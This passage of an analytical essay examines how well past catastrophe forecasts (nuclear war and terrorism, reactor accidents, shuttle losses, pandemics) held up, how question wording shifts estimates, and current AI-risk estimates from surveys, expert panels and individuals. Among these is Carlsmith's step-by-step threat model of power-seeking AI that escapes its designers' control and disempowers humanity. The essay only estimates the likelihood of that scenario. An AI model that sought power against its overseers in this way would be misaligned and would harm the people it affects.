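Only Snow did worse than NASA's managers. The managers' log penalty was 6.8, while the eleven nuclear forecasts other than Snow's had a combined penalty of 4.4. Under the Brier score the order reverses, with 1.0 for the managers and 1.4 for the eleven forecasts. The scoring rule therefore determines whether missing one disaster counts as worse than raising a string of false alarms.

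### Expected and observed events

The probabilities in the table's twelve nuclear forecasts add up to 4.2, which means the forecasters expected 4.2 events between them, and none occurred. Without Snow's forecast, the total is 3.2. If the other eleven forecasts had concerned separate and independent events, the chance of none happening would have been about 1%, which would be strong evidence of exaggeration.

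Most of these forecasts concern the same event. Six of them, from Allison's in 2004 to Garwin's in 2007, cover nearly the same decade. Their probabilities add up to 2.3 expected attacks, but a single terrorist nuclear bomb in an American city would have fulfilled all six. Their average probability was 38%, which implies a 62% chance of a decade without an attack. Treating the six as independent would lower that chance to 4%. The two 1997 forecasts also cover most of that decade, so the nuclear record since 1997 is closer to one observation than to eleven.

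The next table counts the six forecasts as one and adds some sets of questions from earlier cases.

| Forecast | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack, six forecasts from 2004 to 2007 | 0.4 | 0 |
| New nuclear states in 10 years, Lugar survey | 4 | 0 or 1 |
| Declared nuclear powers, 42 questions over 25 years, experts | 7 | 5 |
| Border changes, 40 questions over 25 years | 7 or 8 | 9 |
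| US core melts, Reactor Safety Study | 0.25 | 1 |
| Shuttle losses after Challenger, managers | 0.001 | 1 |
| Shuttle losses after Challenger, engineers | 1.1 | 1 |
| Four AI results by 2025, superforecasters | 0.4 | 4 |
| Four AI results by 2025, experts | 1 | 4 |

The four results in the AI rows were not independent, which is also a problem with the nuclear rows. The AI results stand out partly because they were among the biggest surprises of the 38 resolved questions.

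### Are the forecasts always too high?

Mueller's complaint that worst-case scenarios never come true fits part of this record. Snow was wrong, Garwin's higher figure is nearly ruled out, and Lugar's respondents expected far too many new nuclear states. The non-medical experts were probably much too worried about H5N1.

Estimates of how often machines would fail were too low. Reactor cores melted more often than the Reactor Safety Study's central figure implied, and NASA's managers underestimated the risk of losing a shuttle by a factor of about a thousand. The 1957 estimate of one major reactor accident per million reactor-years also looks too low. Fukushima more or less matches the accident it described, but at the estimated rate there was only a 2% chance of one such accident in the world's 20,000 reactor-years. Forecasters also underestimated how often borders would change and how fast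 AI would improve, though AI progress is not itself a disaster.

Pandemic forecasts went wrong in both directions. The swine flu of 1976 and the bird flu of 2005 did not become pandemics, while the insurance models covered only influenza and so left out the coronavirus that caused COVID-19.

One explanation for the pattern is that people gave estimates that suited their aims. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power as well as regulating it, and NASA's managers had flights to launch, while Allison and Snow wanted governments to act. This can't explain the bird flu survey, in which the people with less professional stake in influenza gave the higher figure. Lack of knowledge explains that result better, because people who are unsure may answer near the middle of the scale, which is too high for most rare events.

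The method also affects the estimate. A calculation built from parts omits every failure the analyst didn't think of, which lowers the result, while an unaided guess has no such downward tendency.

The test is also lopsided because when an event doesn't happen, every forecast above zero looks too high, including a correct one. A 15% forecast of an event that didn't happen is not by itself evidence of exaggeration, and most of the nuclear figures in the first table were below 30%.

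### What made the figures move

Some forecasters revised their figures for good reasons. The Swift Centre's forecasters, for example, lowered their estimate of the probability of a nuclear detonation in Europe in 2022 because of how Russia was fighting.

Officials in 1976, by contrast, went from private doubts about swine flu to certainty in five days without new evidence. Allison's estimate of the chance of nuclear terrorism stayed the same when it should have fallen. His first forecast put it at 51% over ten years, and in 2018 he repeated 51% for a window of about seven years. This raised the implied risk from 7% a year to about 10%, even though more than a decade had passed without an attack.

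The increase from the 1997 experts' 5% to the Lugar survey's 29% is harder to judge. The attacks of September 11, 2001, came between the two surveys and were evidence that some groups wanted to kill thousands of people, but much weaker evidence about whether such groups could get a bomb. The surveys also used different scales. Tetlock and colleagues offered no options between zero and 10%, while Lugar's respondents could write any percentage. Some of the increase may therefore reflect the different scales rather than the attacks.

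### How the question changes the answer

Several experiments have measured how much the wording of a question matters. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, who later helped run the bird flu survey, and two colleagues showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. People who saw the full tree attributed 8% of failures to a branch called "all other problems". The researchers then removed branches that had accounted for another 39% and showed the shortened tree to another group. "All other problems" should have risen to 47%, but this group gave it only 14%. Professional mechanics made the same mistake. Anyone who estimates the risk of a catastrophe from a list of causes is likely to underestimate causes missing from the list, such as the foam that destroyed Columbia.

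Listing more causes raises the total estimate. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students how likely it was that a given death in the United States had natural causes. The average answer was 58%. Other students gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and these added up to 73%.

Adding detail to a story can also make it seem more likely, even though it can only make it less likely. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this in 1982 on 115 professional forecasters and planners. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Its average estimate was 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. Its average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though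 the first question already covered that scenario.

Asking for the probability of each necessary step and multiplying the answers tends to lower the total estimate, whereas listing alternative dangers tends to raise it. At least in the 2024 nuclear survey, the steps implied a much lower risk than people gave directly. The 2008 Oxford survey showed neither effect, perhaps because the same people estimated both the total and the separate dangers and could keep them consistent.

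The response scale may matter even more. In the public survey that ran beside the 2022 tournament, switching from percentages to "1 in X", with examples, made the median estimate of the chance of extinction 750,000 times smaller. The new median, 1 in 15 million, was close to one of the examples, a random newborn's 1 in 10 million chance of becoming president of the United States. The organizers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

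Research on how people read risks offers a partial explanation. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), readers generally find "1 in 20" more worrying than "5%", and "5 in 100" more worrying still. If "1 in X" makes a risk feel larger than a percentage does, someone who wants to express "very unlikely" has to choose a smaller probability in that format. The usual advice is to give a number in more than one format.

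Forecasts can also change with the way a question is framed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, asked some of them how likely an event was by a given year, and others by which year it would reach a given probability. Both questions measure how the event's probability changes over time, but the answers differed for every event in the survey, so the surveyors averaged them. Tetlock and colleagues' proposal to ask for dates instead of probabilities may therefore introduce its own bias.

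Members of the public seem to choose round numbers that suit the length of the period. In *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a survey of American online workers, the median estimates of the chance of human extinction were 1% in 50 years, 5% in 100 and 20% in 500. A constant risk of 1% per 50 years would compound to about 2% in 100 years and 10% in 500. The respondents' estimates rose faster over longer periods than a constant risk would, whereas those of many of Tetlock's forecasters rose too slowly.

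### Warnings that people act on

A forecast can lead people to prevent the disaster it predicts. Suppose a catastrophe has a 40% chance of happening if nobody acts, and a published warning leads governments to halve that risk. Over many such cases the catastrophe happens 20% of the time, so warnings that were correct when published seem to have doubled the real risk. Beard and colleagues note that most estimates assume people will keep reducing risks at about the present rate. They suspect that this assumption usually overstates the danger, though economic growth can also make societies more fragile.

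Fear of nuclear war changed policy, but not always in ways that made war less likely. Scouras credits it as the main motive for the whole series of arms control agreements, from the hotline between Washington and Moscow to the New START treaty. But fear that deterrence might fail also served to justify President Reagan's missile defense program and President George W. Bush's doctrine of preemptive attack.

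A warning can be credited with preventing a catastrophe only if someone acted on it in time and the action affected the cause. Few of the failed forecasts meet both conditions. The superpowers built more warheads in the decade after Snow spoke. The 1976 vaccination program can't explain why swine flu disappeared, because the virus had already failed to spread before the program began. Allison's first forecast has the best claim to credit, because governments took measures against nuclear terrorism, but nobody can say how much those measures reduced the original 51% probability.

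Reassuring estimates can also be self-defeating. Managers who believed a shuttle would fail once in 100,000 flights had little reason to stop launching when they found eroded seals. If low estimates make people careless, the resulting disasters will make the estimates look even less accurate than they were when published.

### The forecasts that people remember

Collections of famous forecasts are not a fair sample of all forecasts. Later writers kept repeating the Lugar survey's striking percentages, and Beard and colleagues give a similar example from geology. Researchers on existential risk often cite one estimate of how frequently supervolcanoes erupt, although many volcanologists think it is pessimistic and most other estimates are lower. Beard and colleagues found more generally that weakly supported figures stay in use after better ones appear.

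People tend to remember estimates that were far off in either direction, both high figures for disasters that never came and low figures for those that did. The shuttle managers' estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure is famous because Challenger exploded and Feynman then asked about it. If the shuttle had never failed, hardly anyone would know the figure. Some authors also adjust their estimates before publishing them. Hellman openly chose evidence that would keep his estimate of the risk of nuclear war from looking alarmist, which lowered the estimate.

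The best protection against judging forecasts by their most famous errors is a complete set recorded in advance, including the dull ones. Only a few such sets exist, and their errors are much smaller than the famous ones. Tetlock's forecasters were off by only a few percentage points on average over 25 years, though their task was easier than most because the period was, in the researchers' word, "placid".

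### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that the historical record makes catastrophes that kill everyone look rarer than they are, because no one is left to look back on them. The "shadow" is the set of past disasters that nobody could have survived to observe.

Their simplest model has one possible disaster, such as the eruption of a supervolcano. It happens with probability P in a given period, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that the disaster happened, given that people are alive to ask:

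PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

Suppose a disaster has a 50% chance of happening and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Survivors would find the disaster in their past about 9% of the time, so their historical record would understate its probability by a factor of 5.5. The error grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we should have no confidence in history as a guide to the probability of events that would certainly kill everyone.

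They applied the argument mainly to asteroids, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and giant solar flares. They argued that the absence of any recent crater from an asteroid 100 kilometers wide is no evidence of how often such asteroids strike, because no one would exist to find the crater if one did. Evidence from elsewhere, such as counts of exploding stars in other galaxies, is less affected. They also criticized the LHC's safety review for treating the solar system's long survival as reassuring. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, by Tegmark and Bostrom, had made the same criticism of earlier reviews.

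The Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the argument in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind the 5.5 but says it is for predicting the record from a known P, when the problem is to estimate P from a known record. That estimate also has to take into account that long survival is itself evidence of a low P.

This example shows how the two effects cancel. Suppose there are 100,000 dangerous planets, where the chance of an eruption is 50% in each period, and 100,000 safer ones, where it is 1 in 11. On both kinds, life has a 1 in 10 chance of surviving an eruption.

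| After 11 periods | Dangerous planets | Safer planets |
|---|---|---|
| Life survives | 139 | 39,100 |
| Life survives and the record contains exactly one eruption | 54 | 3,855 |

As Ćirković and colleagues say, a record of one eruption in 11 periods is typical of dangerous planets that still have life. But hardly any dangerous planets still have life, so someone who finds this record is about 72 times as likely to be on a safer planet, where the true rate matches the record, as on a dangerous one. The same record would give exactly the same odds if the eruptions had been harmless.

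Thomas explains the mistake by pointing to an apparent similarity between the anthropic shadow and fishing with a wide-meshed net. Someone who catches only large fish with such a net has learned nothing about small fish. But the width of the mesh usually has nothing to do with which fish are in the pond, whereas the survival of life depends heavily on how often eruptions happen. A Martian who studied the earth's geology would be in no danger from eruptions there, and should draw the same conclusion from the record as people on earth. *Against Anthropic Shadow* replaces survival with the color of the sky, on a planet where catastrophes can change it. Once observers have the historical record, a blue sky gives them no further evidence about the risk.

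Thomas's reply is convincing about the arithmetic, but it doesn't avoid the dispute over the doomsday argument. People who accept that argument give extra weight to worlds where few people ever live, which are the ones with frequent fatal eruptions. Thomas answers that ordinary reasoning about a coin toss shouldn't depend on how many people the toss might create.

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* extends the idea of the anthropic shadow to forecasters, since everyone who judges old predictions of extinction lives in a world where those predictions failed. By Thomas's reasoning, the failures still count as evidence, but only weakly, because even at the Oxford survey's estimate of extinction risk, humanity was likely to survive this long.

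For nuclear war, the dispute makes little practical difference. The experts in the 2022 tournament thought about 7% of nuclear catastrophes would kill everyone. On that figure, even the formula of Ćirković and colleagues implies that the risk is underestimated by less than 8%. That error is far smaller than the tenfold uncertainty about the annual rate that remains after 81 years without nuclear use.

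## Current AI risk estimates and which lessons apply to them

The AI systems that worry people most are very new or do not exist yet, so they have no track record comparable to the 81 years without a nuclear attack. Nearly every estimate of AI risk is therefore a judgment. Some estimates come from large surveys and some from expert panels, but the most quoted come from individuals.

### Surveys of AI researchers

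In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed authors from leading AI conferences. The 2024 results were still unpublished in October 2025, according to the group's methods *FAQ*, so the latest extinction figures come from the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 participants. The table gives the median answers.

| Event | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that beat humans at every task have "extremely bad" effects, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
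| AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Not asked | 5% | 5% |
| Human inability to control AI causes the same outcome | Not asked | 10% | 10% |
| AI causes the same outcome within 100 years | Not asked | Not asked | 5% |

The median estimate for extinction or disempowerment from inability to control AI was twice the median for extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, even though the first is one case of the second and so can't be more likely. AI Impacts put each question to a different random group, and naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine, as it did when Tversky and Kahneman asked about an invasion of Poland.

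The estimates look higher still when reported as means. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the general question about extinction or disempowerment. The paper's own subjects, who attended a talk on the topic at Harvard, answered a slightly reworded version with a mean of 50.5%. Most of the gap between the two means must reflect who chose to attend.

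Wording also had a large effect on dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, asked half of its respondents for probabilities and half for dates, as the 2016 survey had. The first group gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task within 34 years, and the second group within 17. Combined, the two groups expected machines to master every task by 2047 but every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks.

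Critics have mostly said that the survey exaggerates the risk. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that the questions were framed around existential risk. AI Impacts answers that its invitation did not mention risk, that 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, and that people who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%. These checks make it unlikely that a worried minority produced the result, even though only 15% of the researchers contacted took part.

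The respondents may not have had a good reason for saying 5%. The median was the same for a catastrophe within 100 years as for one at any time, which suggests that many of them used 5% to mean "unlikely but worth worrying about". AI Impacts argues that someone who meant one in a million would have typed 0% or 1%. That seems right, but respondents could still easily have confused 1% with 10%.

The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes another survey, in which more than 4,000 researchers wrote what worried them most about AI instead of giving probabilities. Existential risk did not feature prominently in their answers. This doesn't contradict the 5%, since a person can think extinction possible and still worry more about misinformation. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*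 (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. People could hold that policy preference whether they put the risk at 2% or 50%.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The organizers of the 2022 tournament set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the panel's May and June 2026 survey. The survey used the tournament's definition of a catastrophe, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, but asked for separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. In 2030, AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work in the rapid one.

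| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.1% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the experts' estimates of AI risk are five times as high for the longer periods and more than twelve times as high for the period to 2030. In that scenario, they put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and the median expert attributed two-thirds of the total to AI.

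Getting a single figure would require weighting the scenarios by their probability. The panel's best-known number for this, 23% for rapid progress, is the share of the panel that the average expert thought would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match, not the probability of that scenario. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that the institute corrected its report after critics pointed out that the question had been about other panelists. Unless the middle scenario is worse than both extremes, the experts' overall figure for 2100 is between 2% and 10%.

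The panel also forecast much smaller disasters, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031 if it came at all. Multiplying the two gives about a 15% chance by 2031. This is hard to reconcile with the survey by Saeri and colleagues, whose experts gave each of 18 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of passing a higher threshold within five years. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one would be at least 85%. They are surely not independent, and according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), damage to democracy or privacy on a civilizational scale could also meet the higher threshold. Even so, asking about each risk separately probably raised the total, as it did when Tversky and Koehler asked about causes of death.

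### Personal figures

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, published the most quoted recent figure in September 2026, after a colleague had resigned with a warning about superintelligence. News reports changed the figure faster than the Lugar survey's numbers had changed. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". The same article then gives the deadline as 2030, which more than doubles the implied annual rate. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) omits the ten-year period. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, drops "more than" from the headline and adds the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in the sentence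 Shendruk quotes.

The table sets Hubinger's figure beside others.

| Person | Event | Window | Figure | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | To 2120 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None | 20% | Unknown |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | None | 22% | Unknown |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2024 | Extinction | 30 years | 10% to 20% | 0.4% to 0.7% |
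| Dario Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 25% | Unknown |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | 10 years | Over 10% | Over 1% |

Ord and Hubinger both put the risk at about 10%, but Hubinger's estimate has an annual rate ten times higher and covers only extinction. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". His estimate has no stated time window, so we can't tell whether it agrees with Ord's or Hubinger's.

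Lists of such estimates circulate widely under the name "p(doom)", the probability of doom, and they can give different figures for the same person. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives Hinton's estimate as 10% to 20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives it as 50%. Both figures come from Hinton, who has said that his own impression is above 50% but that he quotes the lower range to allow for the many informed people who disagree. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Christiano, an alignment researcher, at 46%. That was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future, by any route, within ten years of building powerful AI, and it is twice his estimate for an AI takeover. The same list runs from below 0.01% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, but its entries do not all answer the same question.

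### Carlsmith's chain

Few of these people have shown how they reached their number. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It estimates the chance that AI systems seeking power against their designers' wishes will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each probability in the table assumes that everything above it has happened.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
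|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how power would help it | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
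| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, which over 49 years is about 0.1% a year, the same as Ord's rate. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. Raising only the two 40% steps, to 57% each, would double the product.

The main objection to the method is that splitting an event into many steps lowers the estimate. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, however likely the event really is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, called this the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give a step 98% even when they should, and they forget to estimate each step as if the earlier ones had already happened. Carlsmith's fifth step, for example, assumes that AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. In that world, builders and regulators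 have done worse than expected, so the chance that they also fail to contain the problem should be higher than it seems today. A chain of steps also leaves out other routes to the same outcome, such as a government or group using AI to seize power.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct as long as each one is conditional on the earlier ones. But an analyst can just as easily split survival into steps. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, argued in 2022 that humanity has to get many things right to survive. If it needs five successes with an 80% chance each, the risk is 67%. The direction of the bias therefore depends on which outcome the analyst splits up.

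Carlsmith's reviewers provide a partial test. Using the same six steps, Soares arrived at more than 77% and the philosopher David Thorstad at 0.00002%, which implies averages of about 96% and 8% per step. Multiplying the steps therefore did not make a low answer inevitable, though it may have lowered the answers of people without firm views. Six steps with middling values also distort the total far less than the 20 that Mueller multiplied for nuclear terrorism. The sensible precaution is to estimate the total directly as well, and to explain any large difference.

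### Whether risk estimates followed the dates

Between 2020 and 2026, most people who forecast AI came to expect powerful systems sooner, though the shift was not steady. *Thousands of AI Authors* gives the date for an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task as 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey, and 2047 in the 2023 survey. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), which tracks individuals, shows that they moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. All of those who changed their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project again moved their dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

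Early dates for human-level AI are not new, however. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave an even chance of human-level AI around 2040 to 2050. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a similar date. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2050 for AGI, but that figure assumes AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave 80%. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only 40% (half of 80%), and it reaches 50% about seven years later.

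Risk estimates moved much less than the dates. The median for "extremely bad" effects stayed at 5% in all three published surveys. Assuming rapid progress, the 2026 panel's experts gave nearly the same risks as the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 without that assumption, although the two groups are different people. The same panel members have rated AI's overall importance twice, and both experts and superforecasters raised their ratings over nine months. The panel has not published results from a repeated question about catastrophe.

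Most individuals' estimates rose. Carlsmith's doubled within about a year. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave 10% to 25% in 2023 and 25% in 2025. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, apparently went from about 5% to 9% in 2020 after giving more weight to sudden jumps in ability, according to Aird. Christiano's figures are harder to compare because they measure different things. In 2019 he said that failure to align AI would reduce the future's expected value by about 10%, adding, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number". In 2023 he gave 22% for a takeover. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", but gave no number. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave 65% as one of Carlsmith's reviewers and 70% in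 2024, and his forecast dates for AGI have since moved both earlier and later.

Some of this stability is reasonable. Suppose someone thinks that powerful AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it arrives. If they raise the chance that it arrives within ten years from 5% to 30%, their ten-year risk rises sixfold, from 0.5% to 3%. If they raise the chance that it arrives by 2100 from 80% to 90%, their risk for the century only rises from 8% to 9%. Earlier arrival dates should therefore raise short-range estimates a lot and long-range estimates only a little, which is the pattern in the panel's forecasts for slow and rapid progress. The survey question about "extremely bad" effects is conditional on the machines existing, so the answers needn't depend on when they arrive.

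The arithmetic can't explain a rise in estimates with no time limit. People who raised those estimates must have come to think that powerful AI is more dangerous in itself, perhaps because an early arrival leaves less time to make it safe. Both optimistic and pessimistic forecasters on the 2026 panel gave that reason.

### Testing the lessons

The distrust of survey means applies fully to the AI surveys, because they have the same long tail of high answers as Lugar's. But the median doesn't show that between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Anyone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because it gives every answer equal weight, including the high ones. Readers don't have to choose between the mean and the median if a report prints the whole distribution.

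Comparing estimates across time periods works as well for AI as it did for the 1997 forecasts of nuclear use. The panel's figures for rapid progress imply a risk of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year afterwards, so the experts expect the danger to ease once the world has lived with powerful AI for a while. Hubinger's figure for one decade would compound to at least 65% over a century if the risk stayed constant. Nobody has to accept that extrapolation, but it is fair to ask anyone who gives a figure for one decade what risk they expect in the next.

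Allowing for model error matters mostly for extreme estimates. James Fodor, answering Ord in 2020, put the existential risk from unaligned AI at 0.05% over a century. If his argument had a 10% chance of being wrong, and the risk in that case was 5%, the total would be about 0.5%, ten times his figure. The same allowance lowers very high estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Yudkowsky above 95%. If his estimate is taken as 95%, with the same 10% chance of being wrong and 5% risk in that case, the chance of avoiding doom almost triples, from 5% to 14%.

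Averaging many forecasts helps less with AI than it did elsewhere, because both of the tournament's groups were wrong about AI progress in the same direction. Which forecasters are included matters more than how their forecasts are averaged. Samotsvety's forecasters, who also have excellent records, gave a 25% chance in 2022 of misaligned AI taking over by 2100, while the tournament's superforecasters gave 2.1% for an AI catastrophe. The events differ, but hardly enough to explain a twelvefold difference. Hinton lowers his figure to allow for other people's views, so averaging it with theirs counts those views twice.

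Scoring forecasters on nearer questions is the lesson that applies least well to AI risk, though it has some use. In the tournament, short-range accuracy was unrelated to views on long-range risk. A newer result slightly favors the worried side. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a group in which half expected machines to reach human level by 2030 and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance of outcomes like extinction. The group's median forecasts for benchmarks of AI research were mostly right, which is evidence against the idea that people who fear AI believe every claim about it. These forecasts didn't test whether a very capable system would be dangerous, the question on which Carlsmith's reviewers differed most.

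### Where AI differs from the earlier cases

There is no agreed class of past events to count when estimating the risk from AI. Reactor analysts could count broken pipes, and Hellman could start from one event, the Cuban missile crisis. AI can be compared with earlier technologies, none of which caused extinction, or with the arrival of a more capable species, which has often gone badly for less capable ones, and the choice of comparison determines whether the estimate is low or high.

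The risk also depends on what AI can do, which changes from month to month. Nuclear weapons have changed since 1949 too, but not so fast that the early record became irrelevant. Hubinger said that current risks were low when he gave his figure for the decade, so he expects most of the danger to come from systems that don't exist yet. Years without a catastrophe from today's systems are therefore almost no evidence about his estimate. Even a full decade without a catastrophe would favor an estimate of 1% over one of 10% by only 1.1 to 1.

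It is harder to judge how forecasters' interests affect their estimates here than in the earlier cases. NASA's managers had an interest in a low figure and gave one, but Amodei and Hubinger give high figures while working for a company that builds the technology. Shendruk thinks that a number like Hubinger's lends authority to a wild claim and distracts from what is really going on, and a warning about a product's power is also a kind of advertisement. But such a warning also invites regulation, and it is an odd thing for a company to tell its customers. Safety researchers have a more ordinary interest, since concern about the risk funds their work. The best evidence that interests don't explain everything is that, in the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same 5% as the rest. Any bias could raise or lower the estimates, so we can't correct for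 it.

### The dispute over policy

In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecast can rest on past cases, as an insurer's does, or on a tested theory, as an astronomer's forecast of an asteroid impact does. AI risk has neither, so in their view the published figures are feelings turned into numbers. A good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of AI risk are reliable, because overstating every rare danger tenfold would barely worsen a forecaster's score. They also argue that a democratic government that restricts what people may do should give them reasons they can examine, and that a number nobody can check is not such a reason. They prefer policies that make sense across the whole range of estimates.

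Defenders reply that a decision implies a probability whether or not anyone writes it down. AI Impacts argues that when governments choose between rushing a technology and regulating it, they already rely on a guess about its dangers, and that many informed people's guesses are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. More modestly, it says its surveys disprove the claim people used to make that nobody who worked on AI feared extinction. It wants the figures to prompt a proper investigation and doesn't ask anyone to act on the exact numbers.

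The 1976 swine flu program illustrates arguments both for and against estimating probabilities. Officials who had refused to state a probability had no estimate to revise when the virus failed to return. But the health secretary would have acted on any probability above zero, and an estimate is no use to someone who reasons that way. Bengio came close to this position in 2025, when he said that even a 1% chance of a disaster like extinction would be unacceptable.

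The unreliability of these estimates matters more for some decisions than for others. Suppose a safety rule would cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth. The rule would prevent about 3 million expected deaths in today's population under the tournament superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100, and about 25 million under the AI experts' estimate of 3%. A moderately expensive rule is worth having under either estimate, so nobody needs to settle the dispute first. A long halt to all frontier development would be far more expensive, and whether it is worthwhile could depend on which estimate is right. Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger case on decisions of that kind.

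They also have the stronger case against using the numbers as legal limits. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines an option listed by the AI Futures Project, under which outside assessors would enforce a maximum risk, such as a 1% existential risk per company per month. A company at that limit would run an 11% risk over a year, more than Hubinger's minimum for a whole decade, and three such companies would together run a 30% risk over a year. Even if that level were acceptable, an assessor would have to tell 1% a month from 0.1%. Specialists couldn't do that for nuclear war, even with eight decades of history to draw on. A rule that a company must stop if its model passes a particular test of dangerous ability would at least give the assessor something to measure.

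### AI forecasts with close dates

Several published forecasts will resolve soon enough to be scored. The evaluator METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of the software tasks it completes at a given success rate, in hours of expert human work. The probabilities for a major harm event come from multiplying the panel's forecasts as above.

| Forecast by the 2026 panel | Date | Experts | Superforecasters |
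|---|---|---|---|
| Longest time horizon at 80% success | End of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| US, UK or EU restricts the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds | By 2030 | 50% | 50% |
| Time horizon at 80% success reaches 8 hours | Median year | 2030 | 2028 |
| AI event kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | By 2031 | 15% | 17% |
| The same | By 2035 | 31% | 35% |

The forecasts for the end of 2026 look too low. By May 8, before the survey had closed, METR had measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, up from 1.5 hours at the survey's start. The question about restrictions shows how much a result can depend on a definition. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, but the order didn't count under the question's definition because the company had already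 released them.

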